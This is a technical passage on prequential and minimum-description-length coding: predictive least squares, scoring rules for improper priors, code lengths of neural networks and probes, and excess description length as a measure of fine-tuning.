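So with a fixed variance, sequential normalization reverses the distortion instead of removing it. The entry is negative because the wider early forecasts beat the best member of a family that is too narrow. The full criterion proposed by Rissanen and colleagues also estimates the variance from the data. It has no settings to choose, and it attains Rissanen's lower bound if the regression model is true.

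### Predictive least squares

For regression, an analyst can avoid the variance problem by using squared error. Predictive least squares fits the coefficients to the first t − 1 observations, forecasts observation t, and adds up the squared errors:

PLS = Σ (yₜ − forecast from the first t − 1 observations)².

The cumulative loss starts once there are enough observations to determine all of a model's coefficients. Models with more coefficients must start later, so a fair comparison should score every model on the same observations.

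For the readings 0, 0 and 3, in that order, the PLS total is 9. An ordinary fit, which uses one mean for all three, has squared errors that add up to 6. Using the mean up to and including the current reading gives a total of 4, because each reading has already moved the mean towards itself.

Rissanen's formula for squared error, given earlier, implies that each unnecessary coefficient adds about σ² ln n to the expected total squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. Dividing by 2σ² converts this to ½ ln n nats, which equals BIC's penalty per coefficient. The method does not assume a noise variance, so a wrong value cannot affect the ranking.

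### Improper priors and other scoring rules

A flat prior over all real numbers is improper, which means its total weight is infinite. Analysts often use such priors for estimation because multiplying the prior by a constant does not change the posterior. But this multiplies the marginal likelihood by the same constant, so raising the height of a flat prior from 1 to 1,000 would lower a model's cumulative loss by about 10 bits without changing any forecast made after the first reading.

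Only the earliest terms depend on the constant, so one solution is to drop them. James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed this in 1996 as the intrinsic Bayes factor, which uses a training set just large enough to make the posterior proper and averages over the possible choices of that set.

Dawid and Musio keep all the observations and change the loss. They use a scoring rule by Aapo Hyvärinen, which for a single number x and a forecast density q is

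S = 2 (log q)″(x) + [(log q)′(x)]².

Multiplying q by a constant adds a constant to log q, which disappears in the derivatives. A completely flat first forecast scores 0. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the score is [(x − μ)² − 2σ²]/σ⁴. Like log loss, it rewards honest forecasts. If the true variance is 1 and the forecaster has the right mean, the expected score is −1 for an announced variance of 1, −0.75 for 2 and 0 for 1/2.

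Dawid and Musio add up the scores of each model's one-step forecasts. They prove that if one of finitely many candidate models is true, then under suitable conditions it eventually has the lowest total with probability 1. The argument resembles the one for calibration. A wrong model's expected excess score over the true model keeps accumulating, while the random part of the difference is a martingale that grows more slowly.

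Other scoring rules lack the coherence that Fong and Holmes showed to be unique to log loss. With these rules, scoring the whole data set as one joint forecast gives a different result from adding up the one-step scores, and the analyst must choose between them. *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) supports the treatment of improper priors but points to practical difficulties with the approach. Hyvärinen's rule also needs a density with derivatives, so it does not apply to counts or coin tosses. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2017) addresses this case.

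## Prequential code lengths of neural networks

Classical MDL theory adds about ½ log n to the code length for each parameter of a model trained on n examples. This seems to rule out compression by neural networks, which can have millions of weights but only tens of thousands of training examples. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) asked whether such networks compress their data when the receiver must also obtain the network.

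They used two standard sets of training images, 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10. The receiver already has the images, so the sender transmits only the labels. A uniform code, which gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, takes 3.32 bits per label, or 199 kbits (thousands of bits) for MNIST and 166 kbits for CIFAR-10.

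Sending a million weights at the usual 32 bits each would take 32,000 kbits, about 200 times the uniform code for CIFAR-10. Even at the theoretical precision of 1/√n, they would take 7,800 kbits.

A perfect fit to the training data is not evidence of learning, because image networks can reach 100% training accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Code length is more reliable evidence because only a few messages can be short. With 99.9% probability, no code can shorten 50,000 random labels by more than 11 bits.

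The experiments below date from 2018 to 2024. Their records may have been broken since, but papers from 2026 still use the methods.

### Coding in growing blocks

The exact prequential code would require training the network again after every label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives this as the reason for coding in blocks, as Blier and Ollivier did. For CIFAR-10 their procedure was:

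1. Sender and receiver agree on the architecture, the training algorithm and a random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first 10 labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train the network on those 10 examples and get identical weights.
4. The sender encodes labels 11 to 20 with the network's probabilities.
5. Both retrain on all 20 examples, and the sender encodes labels 21 to 40. The amount of data doubles at each round.

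The last network trains on 40,960 images and encodes the labels of the remaining 9,040. If the images are in random order, this block is an ordinary test set for a network trained on 82% of the data.

The network does not learn within a block, so the code is longer than the exact code. Suppose the held-out loss after i examples exceeds its final value by c/i. In a block that runs from t to 2t, the loss on every label then exceeds the final loss by c/t, so the block adds c to the total. Updating after every label would add only c ln 2, or about 0.69c. The table compares retraining schedules between 10 and 50,000 examples. One unit of training work is one training run on all 50,000.

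| When the network retrains | Networks trained | Training work | Increase in excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every label | 49,990 | 25,000 | none |
| When the data have grown by a quarter | 39 | 4.8 | 12% |
| When the data have doubled | 13 | 1.6 | 44% |

If the excess falls more slowly, as 1/√i, doubling increases it by only about 19%. Yang and colleagues used 40 growing blocks for each of 639 image networks. To save time, they started each round of training from the previous weights.

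### The code lengths of 2018

Blier and Ollivier compared the prequential code with several ways of sending the weights.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
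| Two-part, random directions | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they leave out the bits for the labels. In the random-directions code, the weights can move only along a small set of random directions, which both parties generate from a shared seed. The sender transmits one number per direction, 290 for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10.

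The variational code sends the weights with limited precision by replacing each weight with a Gaussian distribution. Its length is the KL divergence of these Gaussians from a prior plus the log loss averaged over networks drawn from them. A weight whose exact value hardly matters therefore takes few bits. The code is never shorter than that of the Bayes mixture with the same prior, and it is longer if the Gaussians approximate the posterior poorly.

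On MNIST the prequential code took 4.10 kbits, or 0.07 bits per label, which is 0.021 times the length of the uniform code. The network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10 the prequential code was 0.27 times as long as the uniform code. The variational code was about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and five to six times as long on MNIST, where Blier and Ollivier give both 22.2 and 24.1 kbits for it. They could not explain why a method designed to minimize code length did so badly. The possible causes they list include imperfect optimization, Gaussian distributions that fit the posterior poorly, and a Bayes mixture that is itself inefficient for networks. They thought the choice of prior was an unlikely cause, since several priors gave similar results.

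The prequential code is short if the network generalizes well from each stretch of data to the next, and its length does not depend directly on the number of weights. On CIFAR-10, the best single network generalized poorly at first, using more than the uniform code's 3.32 bits per label until it had trained on about 1,000 examples. Its total code length matched the uniform code's only after about 5,000 examples, at 16.6 kbits. The first tenth of the labels therefore accounts for 37% of the final 45.3 kbits.

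This is the catch-up phenomenon described earlier. Choosing the best of four models for each block reduced the total to 34.6 kbits, which is the code length of one switching pattern and not of any single type of network. Encoding the choices takes only about 26 bits. Switching between different stopping times of one network worked almost as well, at 34.9 kbits. Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021), in *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, object that Blier and Ollivier needed switching because they had not corrected their networks' overconfidence on small samples.

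### Continuous training with replay

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, replaced the blocks with a single network that trains continuously. For each new batch of examples, the learner goes through four steps:

1. Forecast the labels and add the log loss to the total.
2. Use the batch to adjust the network's confidence.
3. Train the weights on the batch.
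4. Train on batches of earlier examples.

Step 4, called replay, replaces the repeated passes over the data in ordinary training. Reading old examples from disk in random order is slow, so Bornschein and colleagues used 25 to 100 "replay streams" that each read the stored data in order. After t examples, a stream jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes it equally likely to be at any point in the data seen so far.

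Step 2 is forward calibration. A network's last layer converts scores into probabilities, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the top choice. Suppose a ten-class network is right 80% of the time but always gives its top choice a probability of 99.9% and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. Its average loss is 2.63 bits per label. If it gave its top choice 80% instead, the loss would be 1.36 bits. Forward calibration adjusts the multiplier on each batch after computing the loss on it, so it needs no separate calibration data. The block-wise version sets aside 10% of the data for calibration.

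The table gives the shortest codes, converted from nats. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Labels | Code length (kbits) | Ratio to uniform code | Average loss per label (bits) | Final network's test loss (bits) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.9 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ |
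| CIFAR-100 | 125.5 | 0.38 | 2.51 | 1.59 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| ImageNet | 2,784 | 0.22 | 2.17 | 1.53 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ |

In every row, the average loss was 1.4 to 1.8 times the final network's test loss. The average was a valid but loose upper bound on held-out loss, as expected when the learning curve is falling.

The CIFAR-10 code was 30% shorter than the single-network code of 2018, but only 8% shorter than the code with switching. The previous figure for ImageNet, from 2020, was 4,790 kbits. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from a better network. Weight standardization, which rescales the weights of the convolutional layers, shortened the code by 8.5 kbits on its own, compared with 0.9 kbits for forward calibration.

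One run of continuous training took about as much computation as ordinary training, which needed 8.0 × 10¹⁵ operations for the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. However, a network that keeps training from old weights often generalizes worse than one trained from scratch on the same data. On CIFAR-100, with a large computing budget, training from scratch in blocks gave a shorter code than continuous training. One network misclassified 32.0% of CIFAR-100 test images after online training and 28.1% after ordinary training. The code length therefore describes the learning curve of the online learner, which may be worse than that of the network an analyst would use.

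### Choosing inputs and causal arrows

Early losses can also distinguish models that end up with similar held-out losses. Bornschein and colleagues made coloured images by superimposing three MNIST digits, one each in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with its red digit. After 100,000 examples, networks that used only the red channel had nearly the same held-out loss as networks that used all three, but their code length was about 430 bits shorter. Most of this difference arose during the first 2,000 examples, while the three-channel networks were learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

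The 2021 paper applied the same effect to causal structure. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable has a probability distribution given its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. A diagram's score is its cumulative log loss, which splits into one sum per variable. Five variables allow 29,280 diagrams, but scoring them all requires only 80 distributions, because each variable has 16 possible sets of parents. With a neural network for each distribution, about six block boundaries and two learning rates, the method took 960 training runs. At 5 to 15 minutes each, the runs take a total of 80 to 240 hours on ordinary processors, and they can be done in parallel.

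In one test, A influences B and B influences C. Forecasts of A from both B and C were clearly worse than forecasts from B alone with 100 examples, but just as good with 1,000. The cumulative loss included that early difference, and diagrams with arrows between every pair of variables had total losses more than 70 bits higher than the best diagrams. The three best were A→B→C, A←B→C and A←B←C, which passive observation cannot tell apart because they imply the same statistical independences.

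On 20 random five-variable diagrams with strongly nonlinear links, the method found a diagram equivalent to the true one in 12 cases. On 11 proteins in human immune cells, its best diagram had 16 missing, extra or reversed arrows compared with the accepted one. Two other methods had 19 and 22 such errors, but 16 is still a lot for a network with about 20 links.

### Transformers on a drifting stream

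In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) applied the cumulative score to predicting where each of 37 million photographs was taken, going through them in chronological order. They used a transformer, a type of network that can base each prediction on a window of earlier items, here the most recent photographs and their locations. They also trained its weights continuously, with replay of earlier examples.

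An online learner must forecast each outcome before seeing it, but can easily break this rule. The transformer therefore had to use the labels of earlier photographs without access to the current photograph's label. When Bornschein and colleagues also trained the image-processing layers from scratch, they removed batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each example using averages over its whole batch. Those averages can leak information from later examples into a forecast.

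The system predicted 67% of locations correctly when trained from scratch, compared with about 37% for the 2022 method. A version that processed the photographs with a fixed, pretrained network reached 70%. A version with a weaker pretrained network reached 59%, and one experiment without the window of recent examples reached only 19%. Ordinary training that treats the photographs as i.i.d. gets 10% to 20% right on held-out images. The window's large advantage suggests that neighbouring photographs often come from nearby places. High accuracy on the stream therefore does not imply high accuracy on an isolated photograph.

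### Probing what a representation contains

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal activations of a frozen network. Researchers commonly take high probe accuracy as evidence that the activations encode the property, but a probe can also memorize. John Hewitt and Percy Liang demonstrated this in 2019 with control tasks, which assign each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears.

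In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who has the activations. They encoded the tags in blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, retraining the probe each time. The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, on about 950,000 words of English with 45 tags. A uniform code would take about 5,100 kbits.

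| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kbits) | Code length, random tags (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Accuracy is misleading at layer 0. This layer represents each word without its context, so a probe cannot tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The random tags depend only on the word, so a probe that has memorized them can do better, but it has to see each word before it can know its tag. Suppose a text has 40,000 distinct words and the random tags have an entropy of 4 bits. No code can then send the tags in much less than 160 kbits, however accurate the probe becomes. Real tags follow regularities that the probe can learn from a small part of the data, so the later blocks take few bits to encode. Code length reflects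 this difference because it covers the whole learning curve, whereas accuracy measures only the end.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, ranking the tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by code length gave the wrong order in none. The order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy varied between random seeds, but their code lengths remained well separated.

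Voita and Titov also computed variational code lengths, which agreed closely with the prequential ones, at 163 and 267 kbits for layer 0. They suggest that Blier and Ollivier's poor results came from their particular variational method. On a task with only 6,851 training examples, the prequential code was longer than the variational one, by 38% at layer 0. Block coding is least efficient on small datasets because the first rounds of training have few examples.

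### Uses in 2026

Probing by code length has since spread to other kinds of model. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes Chronos, a time-series model, and trains the probe online with replay streams. It includes control tasks with random labels, because a good probe should compress the real labels but not the random ones. A probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it, so the paper also looks for such use by removing the property from the activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the method to explanations that highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's answer, and tests whether the importance scores make the model's answers easier to compress.

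*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares how a language model learns from examples by reading them in its context window and by training on them. Both learning curves are prequential code lengths for the same text, so they share a unit. Computing the curve for reading takes a single pass over the text with no retraining, because the model predicts each word from all the earlier ones.

Training a language model in a single pass over its data also gives the code length. The model predicts each batch before training on it, so the code length is the area under the training loss curve. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, object to using this total to measure how much a model has learned, because it includes the randomness in the data. A model that correctly assigns a probability of one half to each outcome of a million fair coin tosses still uses a million bits.

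Their alternative transmits a student model instead of the data. The student generates candidate training batches, and a stronger teacher model selects one so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. The message records only the selections, and its length grows at each step by about the KL divergence between teacher and student. It is often orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code, and takes about one bit per parameter for large language models. But it does not reproduce the original data, so it cannot replace the prequential score as a record of forecasts.

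### Objections to the code length

Retraining a single network in blocks takes a manageable amount of compute, and replay reduces it to about that of ordinary training. Compute is a larger problem when there are many candidate models to compare. The causal method needed 960 runs for five variables. For 11 proteins, it had to limit each variable to four parents and search only some of the possible causal diagrams.

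Bornschein and colleagues compared training methods by running up to 250 random combinations of settings and reporting the best results. Choosing the best run on the same data is allowed if the sender also transmits which of the 250 settings was used. This takes 8 bits, which is negligible next to a code length of 31.9 kbits. The search multiplies the computing time, and the 8 bits do not account for the years of research on these same data sets that shaped the networks and the ranges of settings.

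A network's code length depends on the random seed and the order of the examples. Bornschein and colleagues shuffled each image set once and used that order throughout. In the protein study, the score ranges of several diagrams over three random seeds overlapped, so no diagram was clearly best.

**The learner's own program.** The receiver also needs the program that builds and trains the network, but the code lengths above leave it out. Bornschein and colleagues (2024) use the length of the source code plus all the libraries it needs as an upper bound on the program's size. They ignore this term when two methods differ by a few lines of code, but say that it should count when the methods are very different.

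The omission matters for small data sets. The MNIST labels take only 3.0 kbits, or about 380 bytes, while a 10-kilobyte training script would add 80 kbits and the libraries far more. For ImageNet, the same script would add only 3%. Pretrained networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. The 70% result on the photograph stream assumes that the receiver already has the pretrained network, whereas the 67% result does not.

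The catch-up problem also affects the newer code lengths. In the 2022 ImageNet experiments, the convolutional network VGG++ had a code 260 kbits shorter than that of the transformer DeiT-S. But after training on all the data, VGG++'s test loss was 0.33 bits per image higher than DeiT-S's. At that rate, DeiT-S would need about 780,000 more images for its total code length to catch up. Dropping the early losses, as described earlier, would avoid this problem.

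## What the gap between cumulative and final loss measures

The receiver of a prequential code ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, so Blier and Ollivier inferred that the message must contain a description of the network. They suggested measuring this description by subtraction. The prequential code length is the length of the message needed to send the labels to a receiver who does not know the weights, and the final network's log loss on the same labels is the length needed if the receiver already knows them. They interpreted the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data.

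They gave no proof, and random labels show that the idea needs care. Suppose a network memorizes 50,000 random labels in ten classes. It cannot predict a label it has not seen, so its cumulative loss is at least 166 kbits, but its final training loss is close to zero. Subtracting the final loss from the cumulative loss implies that the weights contain about 166 kbits, none of which helps classify a new image.

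Later work subtracts one of three losses, multiplied by the number of observations n, from the cumulative loss. The table shows each result for the ten coin tosses scored earlier, assuming the coin's true chance of heads is 70%, and for the random labels, assuming forecasts for unseen images stayed uniform during the run.

| Loss subtracted, n times | Name of the gap | Ten tosses (bits) | Random labels (kbits) |
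|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable loss | Surplus description length | 0.14 | 0 |
| Final model's loss on new data | Excess description length (EDL) | 0.05 | 0 at most |
| Final model's loss on its training data | Prequential regret | 1.63 | 166 |

The regret here is slightly below the 1.73 bits given earlier because it compares Laplace's rule with its own final forecast of 75% heads rather than with the best coin in hindsight. A trained model's loss is usually below the best achievable loss on its training data and above it on new data, so the regret is usually the largest of the three gaps and EDL the smallest. Regret minus EDL is exactly n times the generalization gap, which is the final model's test loss minus its training loss.

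### Surplus description length

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) introduced the surplus in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* to compare representations of data, such as the activations of different pretrained networks. They objected that code length can rank two representations differently depending on how many labels are available.

In one of their examples, the inputs are random 100-bit strings, and the label is 1 if a fixed but unknown subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that sees only the noisy copy loses 0.47 bits per label, however many labels it has seen. An ideal probe on the strings loses one bit each time a string gives new information about the subset, which happens 100 times, and nothing after that.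 The code length is therefore shorter for the noisy copy up to 213 labels and shorter for the strings from then on. The best achievable loss is zero, so the surplus is 100 bits for the strings and infinite for the noisy copy, regardless of sample size.

The same reversal occurred on the MNIST digits. Whitney and colleagues compared the raw pixels, a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the compressed code of an autoencoder, which is a network trained to reconstruct its input. The figures are in nats.

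| | Pretrained network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Code length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus over 0.1 nats per label | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |

The last row uses a version of the surplus with a tolerance ε, a loss that the analyst considers good enough:

surplus = Σ max(0, R(i) − ε),

summed over all training sizes i. With 60 labels no probe had reached 0.1 nats, so the method gave only lower bounds and did not pick a winner.

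Without the tolerance, the surplus over the best achievable loss is infinite for ordinary statistical models, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded. By Rissanen's result, learning k parameters adds about (k/2) ln n nats to the cumulative loss over n observations, which grows without limit even when the only parameter is a coin's bias. If a model has ten parameters and the tolerance is 0.01 nats above the best achievable loss, the learner reaches it after about 500 observations, with a surplus of 29 nats. Each tenfold tightening of the tolerance adds another 11.5 nats.

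The choice of tolerance can also decide the ranking. At 0.5 bits per label, the noisy copy has no surplus and the strings have a surplus of about 50 bits. Whitney and colleagues recommend fixing the tolerance for each benchmark, for example at the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

Their estimator stops at the first sample size where the loss falls to the tolerance, which is correct only if the learning curve never rises again. For Laplace's rule on a fair coin with a tolerance of 1.05 bits, it would stop before the first toss and report zero, although the curve later rises above the tolerance and adds about 0.3 bits.

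On part-of-speech tags, the lowest layer of ELMo had the shortest code length with 461 labels, and the middle layer had the shortest with 474,838. The surpluses printed for the larger sample are inconsistent with the code lengths. A surplus over 0.1 nats must be at least the code length minus 0.1 nats per label, which is 5,165 nats for the middle layer and 17,985 for the top one, but the printed surpluses are 2,765 and 7,070. Coarse numerical integration may explain the mismatch. The middle layer has both the shortest code length and the smallest printed surplus.

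### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues study fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model continues training on a small set of examples for one task. The best achievable loss is usually unknown there, and the examples may run out before the model comes near it. They therefore subtract the loss that the final model actually reaches on a test set:

EDL = L(n) − n · (test loss of the final model).

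An analyst can compute the EDL from the losses in the first pass over the training data and one evaluation on test data. For the best CIFAR-10 code of 2022, the EDL is 31.9 − 17.5 = 14.4 kbits, or 0.29 bits per label, based on the code length and test loss given earlier.

They prove that the expected EDL is not negative under a condition they call population monotonicity. This condition requires that the next update does not raise the expected loss on new data, whatever state the model is in. By the earlier identity for i.i.d. data, the expected EDL is the sum, over the successive models, of each model's expected loss on new data minus the final model's. Under population monotonicity, no earlier model has a lower expected loss than the final one, so no term is negative.

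The condition is much stronger than necessary, since the conclusion holds as long as the final model does no worse than the average along the run. Donoway and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent with a small enough step size among the algorithms that satisfy the condition. But if a model is already at the optimum, reacting to a noisy example can only make it worse, however small the step. For example, Laplace's rule on a fair coin starts at the optimum, and its expected EDL is −0.085 bits after one toss and −0.12 after three. Further passes over the same data also count as updates, and they can raise the test loss through overfitting.

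The claim that EDL converges to the surplus also needs qualification. In this comparison, Donoway and colleagues take the surplus over the n training examples, without a tolerance. They prove only that the difference between EDL and the surplus, divided by n, goes to zero. This is a weak result, because each quantity divided by n also goes to zero whenever the learner approaches the best achievable loss. Suppose the model's excess over the best achievable loss after i examples is 1/√i bits. After 10,000 examples, the surplus is about 200 bits. The final model's excess is 0.01 bits per example, so EDL subtracts 100 bits from the surplus and is only about half as large. It stays at about half however large n becomes. More generally, if the excess falls as i^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, EDL tends to a fraction a of the surplus, so slower learning makes EDL a smaller share of the surplus.

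### A lower bound on the improvement

Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound on how much training improves the expected loss. Their own identity gives the opposite:

initial loss − final loss = (initial loss − average loss along the run) + EDL/n,

with every loss an expected loss on new data. For a learner that satisfies their condition, the bracket is never negative. EDL/n is therefore at most the total improvement, which makes it a lower bound.

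The EDL per example can be much smaller than the improvement in loss. The CIFAR-10 network began at about 3.32 bits per label, the loss of a uniform forecast, and ended at 0.35, an improvement of 2.97 bits. Its EDL/n was 0.29 bits, a tenth of that. In a more extreme case, a single example might cut a model's loss from two bits to zero. After 1,000 examples the EDL is still two bits, or 0.002 per example, while the improvement is two bits on every future example. So fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot even when the EDL is small. Donoway and colleagues rely on this when they look for skills that a few bits can unlock.

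### Random labels and surprising labels

Donoway and colleagues state that the expected EDL is zero when the labels are random. This is true if the model's forecasts for new inputs are uniform throughout. Suppose a model learns 1,000 random yes-or-no labels. It loses one bit on each in the first pass, then memorizes them over further passes and becomes overconfident, giving 90% to one answer on every new input. Its test loss is 1.737 bits per label, so its EDL is 1,000 − 1,737 = −737 bits. Their proof rules out negative values by assuming the monotonicity condition, which this model violates.

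EDL on random labels can also be positive. A model that starts with 90% forecasts and learns to forecast 50% has an EDL above zero because it has learned that the labels are unpredictable, even though nothing connects them to the inputs. The random-label control is still a useful check, but a result near zero requires a model that is well calibrated at both the start and the end.

In another of their toy models, a learner considers m equally likely rules and sees an example whose label only one rule predicts. With 1,024 rules, the learner gives that label a probability of 1/1,024, so its loss is 10 bits. If the rule settles all future labels, the final loss is zero and the EDL is 10 bits. This exceeds the limit Donoway and colleagues state for the example's contribution to EDL, which is the logarithm of the number of possible labels, or one bit for a yes-or-no label.

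Such labels are rare. The label on this input conveys 0.011 bits on average over the 1,024 possible rules, and no yes-or-no label can convey more than one bit on average. The mutual information between a label and the rule is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. It can never exceed the entropy of either, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can far exceed the label's entropy.

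### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Donoway and colleagues want to tell whether fine-tuning elicits a skill the model already had or teaches it a new one. Either way, the model can start from the same poor performance and end at the same good performance. The distinction matters for safety because someone with little data could elicit a dangerous skill the model already has.

They model teaching as a task made up of many separate facts. Suppose there are 100 facts, each example tests one of them at random, and a single exposure lowers the loss on later examples of that fact by one bit. With u = n/100, the expected EDL after n examples is about 100 · [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)] bits.

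| Examples | Facts seen | EDL (bits) | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 63 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 519 | 99 | 97 | 0.19 |

The EDL per example rises, peaks at 179 examples and then falls. Donoway and colleagues place the phase of accelerating growth near the point where the model has seen every fact, which takes 519 examples on average. But by their formula, growth in total EDL stops accelerating at 100 examples.

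They propose this hump as the signature of teaching. In elicitation, the EDL per example should fall from the start, because the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. They caution that if a model must also learn an answer format, such as "The answer is X", it shows an early burst of learning unrelated to the skill, so they advise scoring only the answer. They also caution that a rule applying to a fraction π of inputs adds only π times its benefit to the average improvement, so EDL can be low even when the gain on rare inputs is large.

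The signature is ambiguous in a more basic way, because the formula depends only on the shape of the loss curve and any loss that decays exponentially produces the same hump. If the decay is fast enough, the peak comes before the smallest sample size tested, and the analyst sees only the falling part. A new skill that is easy to learn would then look like one the model already had.

An intervention distinguishes teaching from elicitation better than the shape of a curve does. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a component skill beforehand, such as multiplication, turned a later task from teaching-like to elicitation-like and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of 10 to 100. Their experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and a model trained on simple stories. The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), covers arithmetic,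 reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large fraction of a model's best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by limiting the number of trained parameters instead of the data. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. At 32 bits each, these parameters can hold at most 320 to 3,200 bits.

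EDL divided by the number of trained parameters is also meant to predict when fine-tuning a small set of added weights will do worse than fine-tuning the whole model. Donoway and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. A storage limit should not depend on what the parameters store, so a difference this large suggests that something else sets the threshold. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open.

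### Does the regret describe the weights?

Yang and colleagues return to the idea that the message contains the network, and subtract the training loss as Blier and Ollivier did. They exclude EDL as a measure of a model's complexity because it depends on a test set. Their theorem is

expected regret ≥ I(labels; weights | images) + KL(true label probabilities ‖ prequential forecasts).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the training labels and the trained weights, given the images. If training is deterministic, this term equals the entropy of the weights given the images. That entropy is the average length of the best code for the weights that could be designed by someone who knows the images and how training turns every possible set of labels into weights.

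The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as would an ideal observer who sees the images and the final weights and knows the training procedure and the true label probabilities. The proof is short:

1. The regret is the log of the ratio between the trained network's probability for the labels and the prequential forecasts' probability for them.
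2. By the assumption, putting the ideal observer's probability in place of the network's can only lower this ratio.
3. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability for the labels divided by their true probability equals the probability of the weights given images and labels, divided by their probability given the images alone.
4. Taking averages turns the log of that last ratio into the mutual information. The rest becomes the KL divergence.

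Yang and colleagues cannot check the assumption directly for a real network, but they argue that it holds when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. They expect it to fail if the network underfits, or if the labels can be almost fully recovered from its weights. The second case may be typical. With a fixed random seed, changing one label changes the gradients in every pass over the data, so the final weights will almost certainly differ in some decimal place. The ideal observer could then infer the labels with certainty, and the assumption would require a training loss of exactly zero.

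The failure does little harm, because a similar bound needs no assumption. The expected cumulative loss equals the entropy of the labels given the images plus the same KL divergence, and the weights cannot contain more information about the labels than that entropy. So the expected cumulative loss is always at least the right-hand side of the theorem. The theorem adds that the bound still holds after subtracting the training loss, which is close to zero in the cases the theorem is meant for.

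By the same argument, information in the weights may account for little of the regret. The mutual information is at most the entropy of the labels given the images, which depends on the data and not on the network. If 1% of CIFAR-10's labels were mistakes spread evenly over the other nine classes, this limit would be 0.11 bits per image, or 5.6 kbits for the whole set, while the shortest prequential code is 31.9 kbits. If every label followed with certainty from its image, the limit would be zero. Almost all of the regret then comes from the KL term, the extra bits used to encode labels before the network has learned to recognize the objects. With random labels the limit is 166 kbits, and a network that memorizes them can reach it.

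### A generalization bound that excludes nothing

Yang and colleagues use a 2003 result by Avrim Blum and John Langford to turn their theorem into bounds on test error. Suppose m + n examples are drawn and split at random into m for training and n for testing. If a short description, together with all the inputs, determines every answer, the test error is unlikely to be far above the training error. This guarantee weakens as the description gets longer.

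The distribution over weights depends on which images are in the training set, so Yang and colleagues make the description name the split as well as the weights. There are C(m + n, m) possible splits, the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. For training with random elements, the bound is

kl(training error ‖ overall error) ≤ (1/m) · [ln C(m + n, m) + further positive terms],

where the overall error covers training and test examples together and kl is the KL divergence between two coins with those error rates.

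Now suppose that the training error is a and every single test answer is wrong. The overall error is p = (ma + n)/(m + n), so 1 − p = (1 − a) · m/(m + n) and

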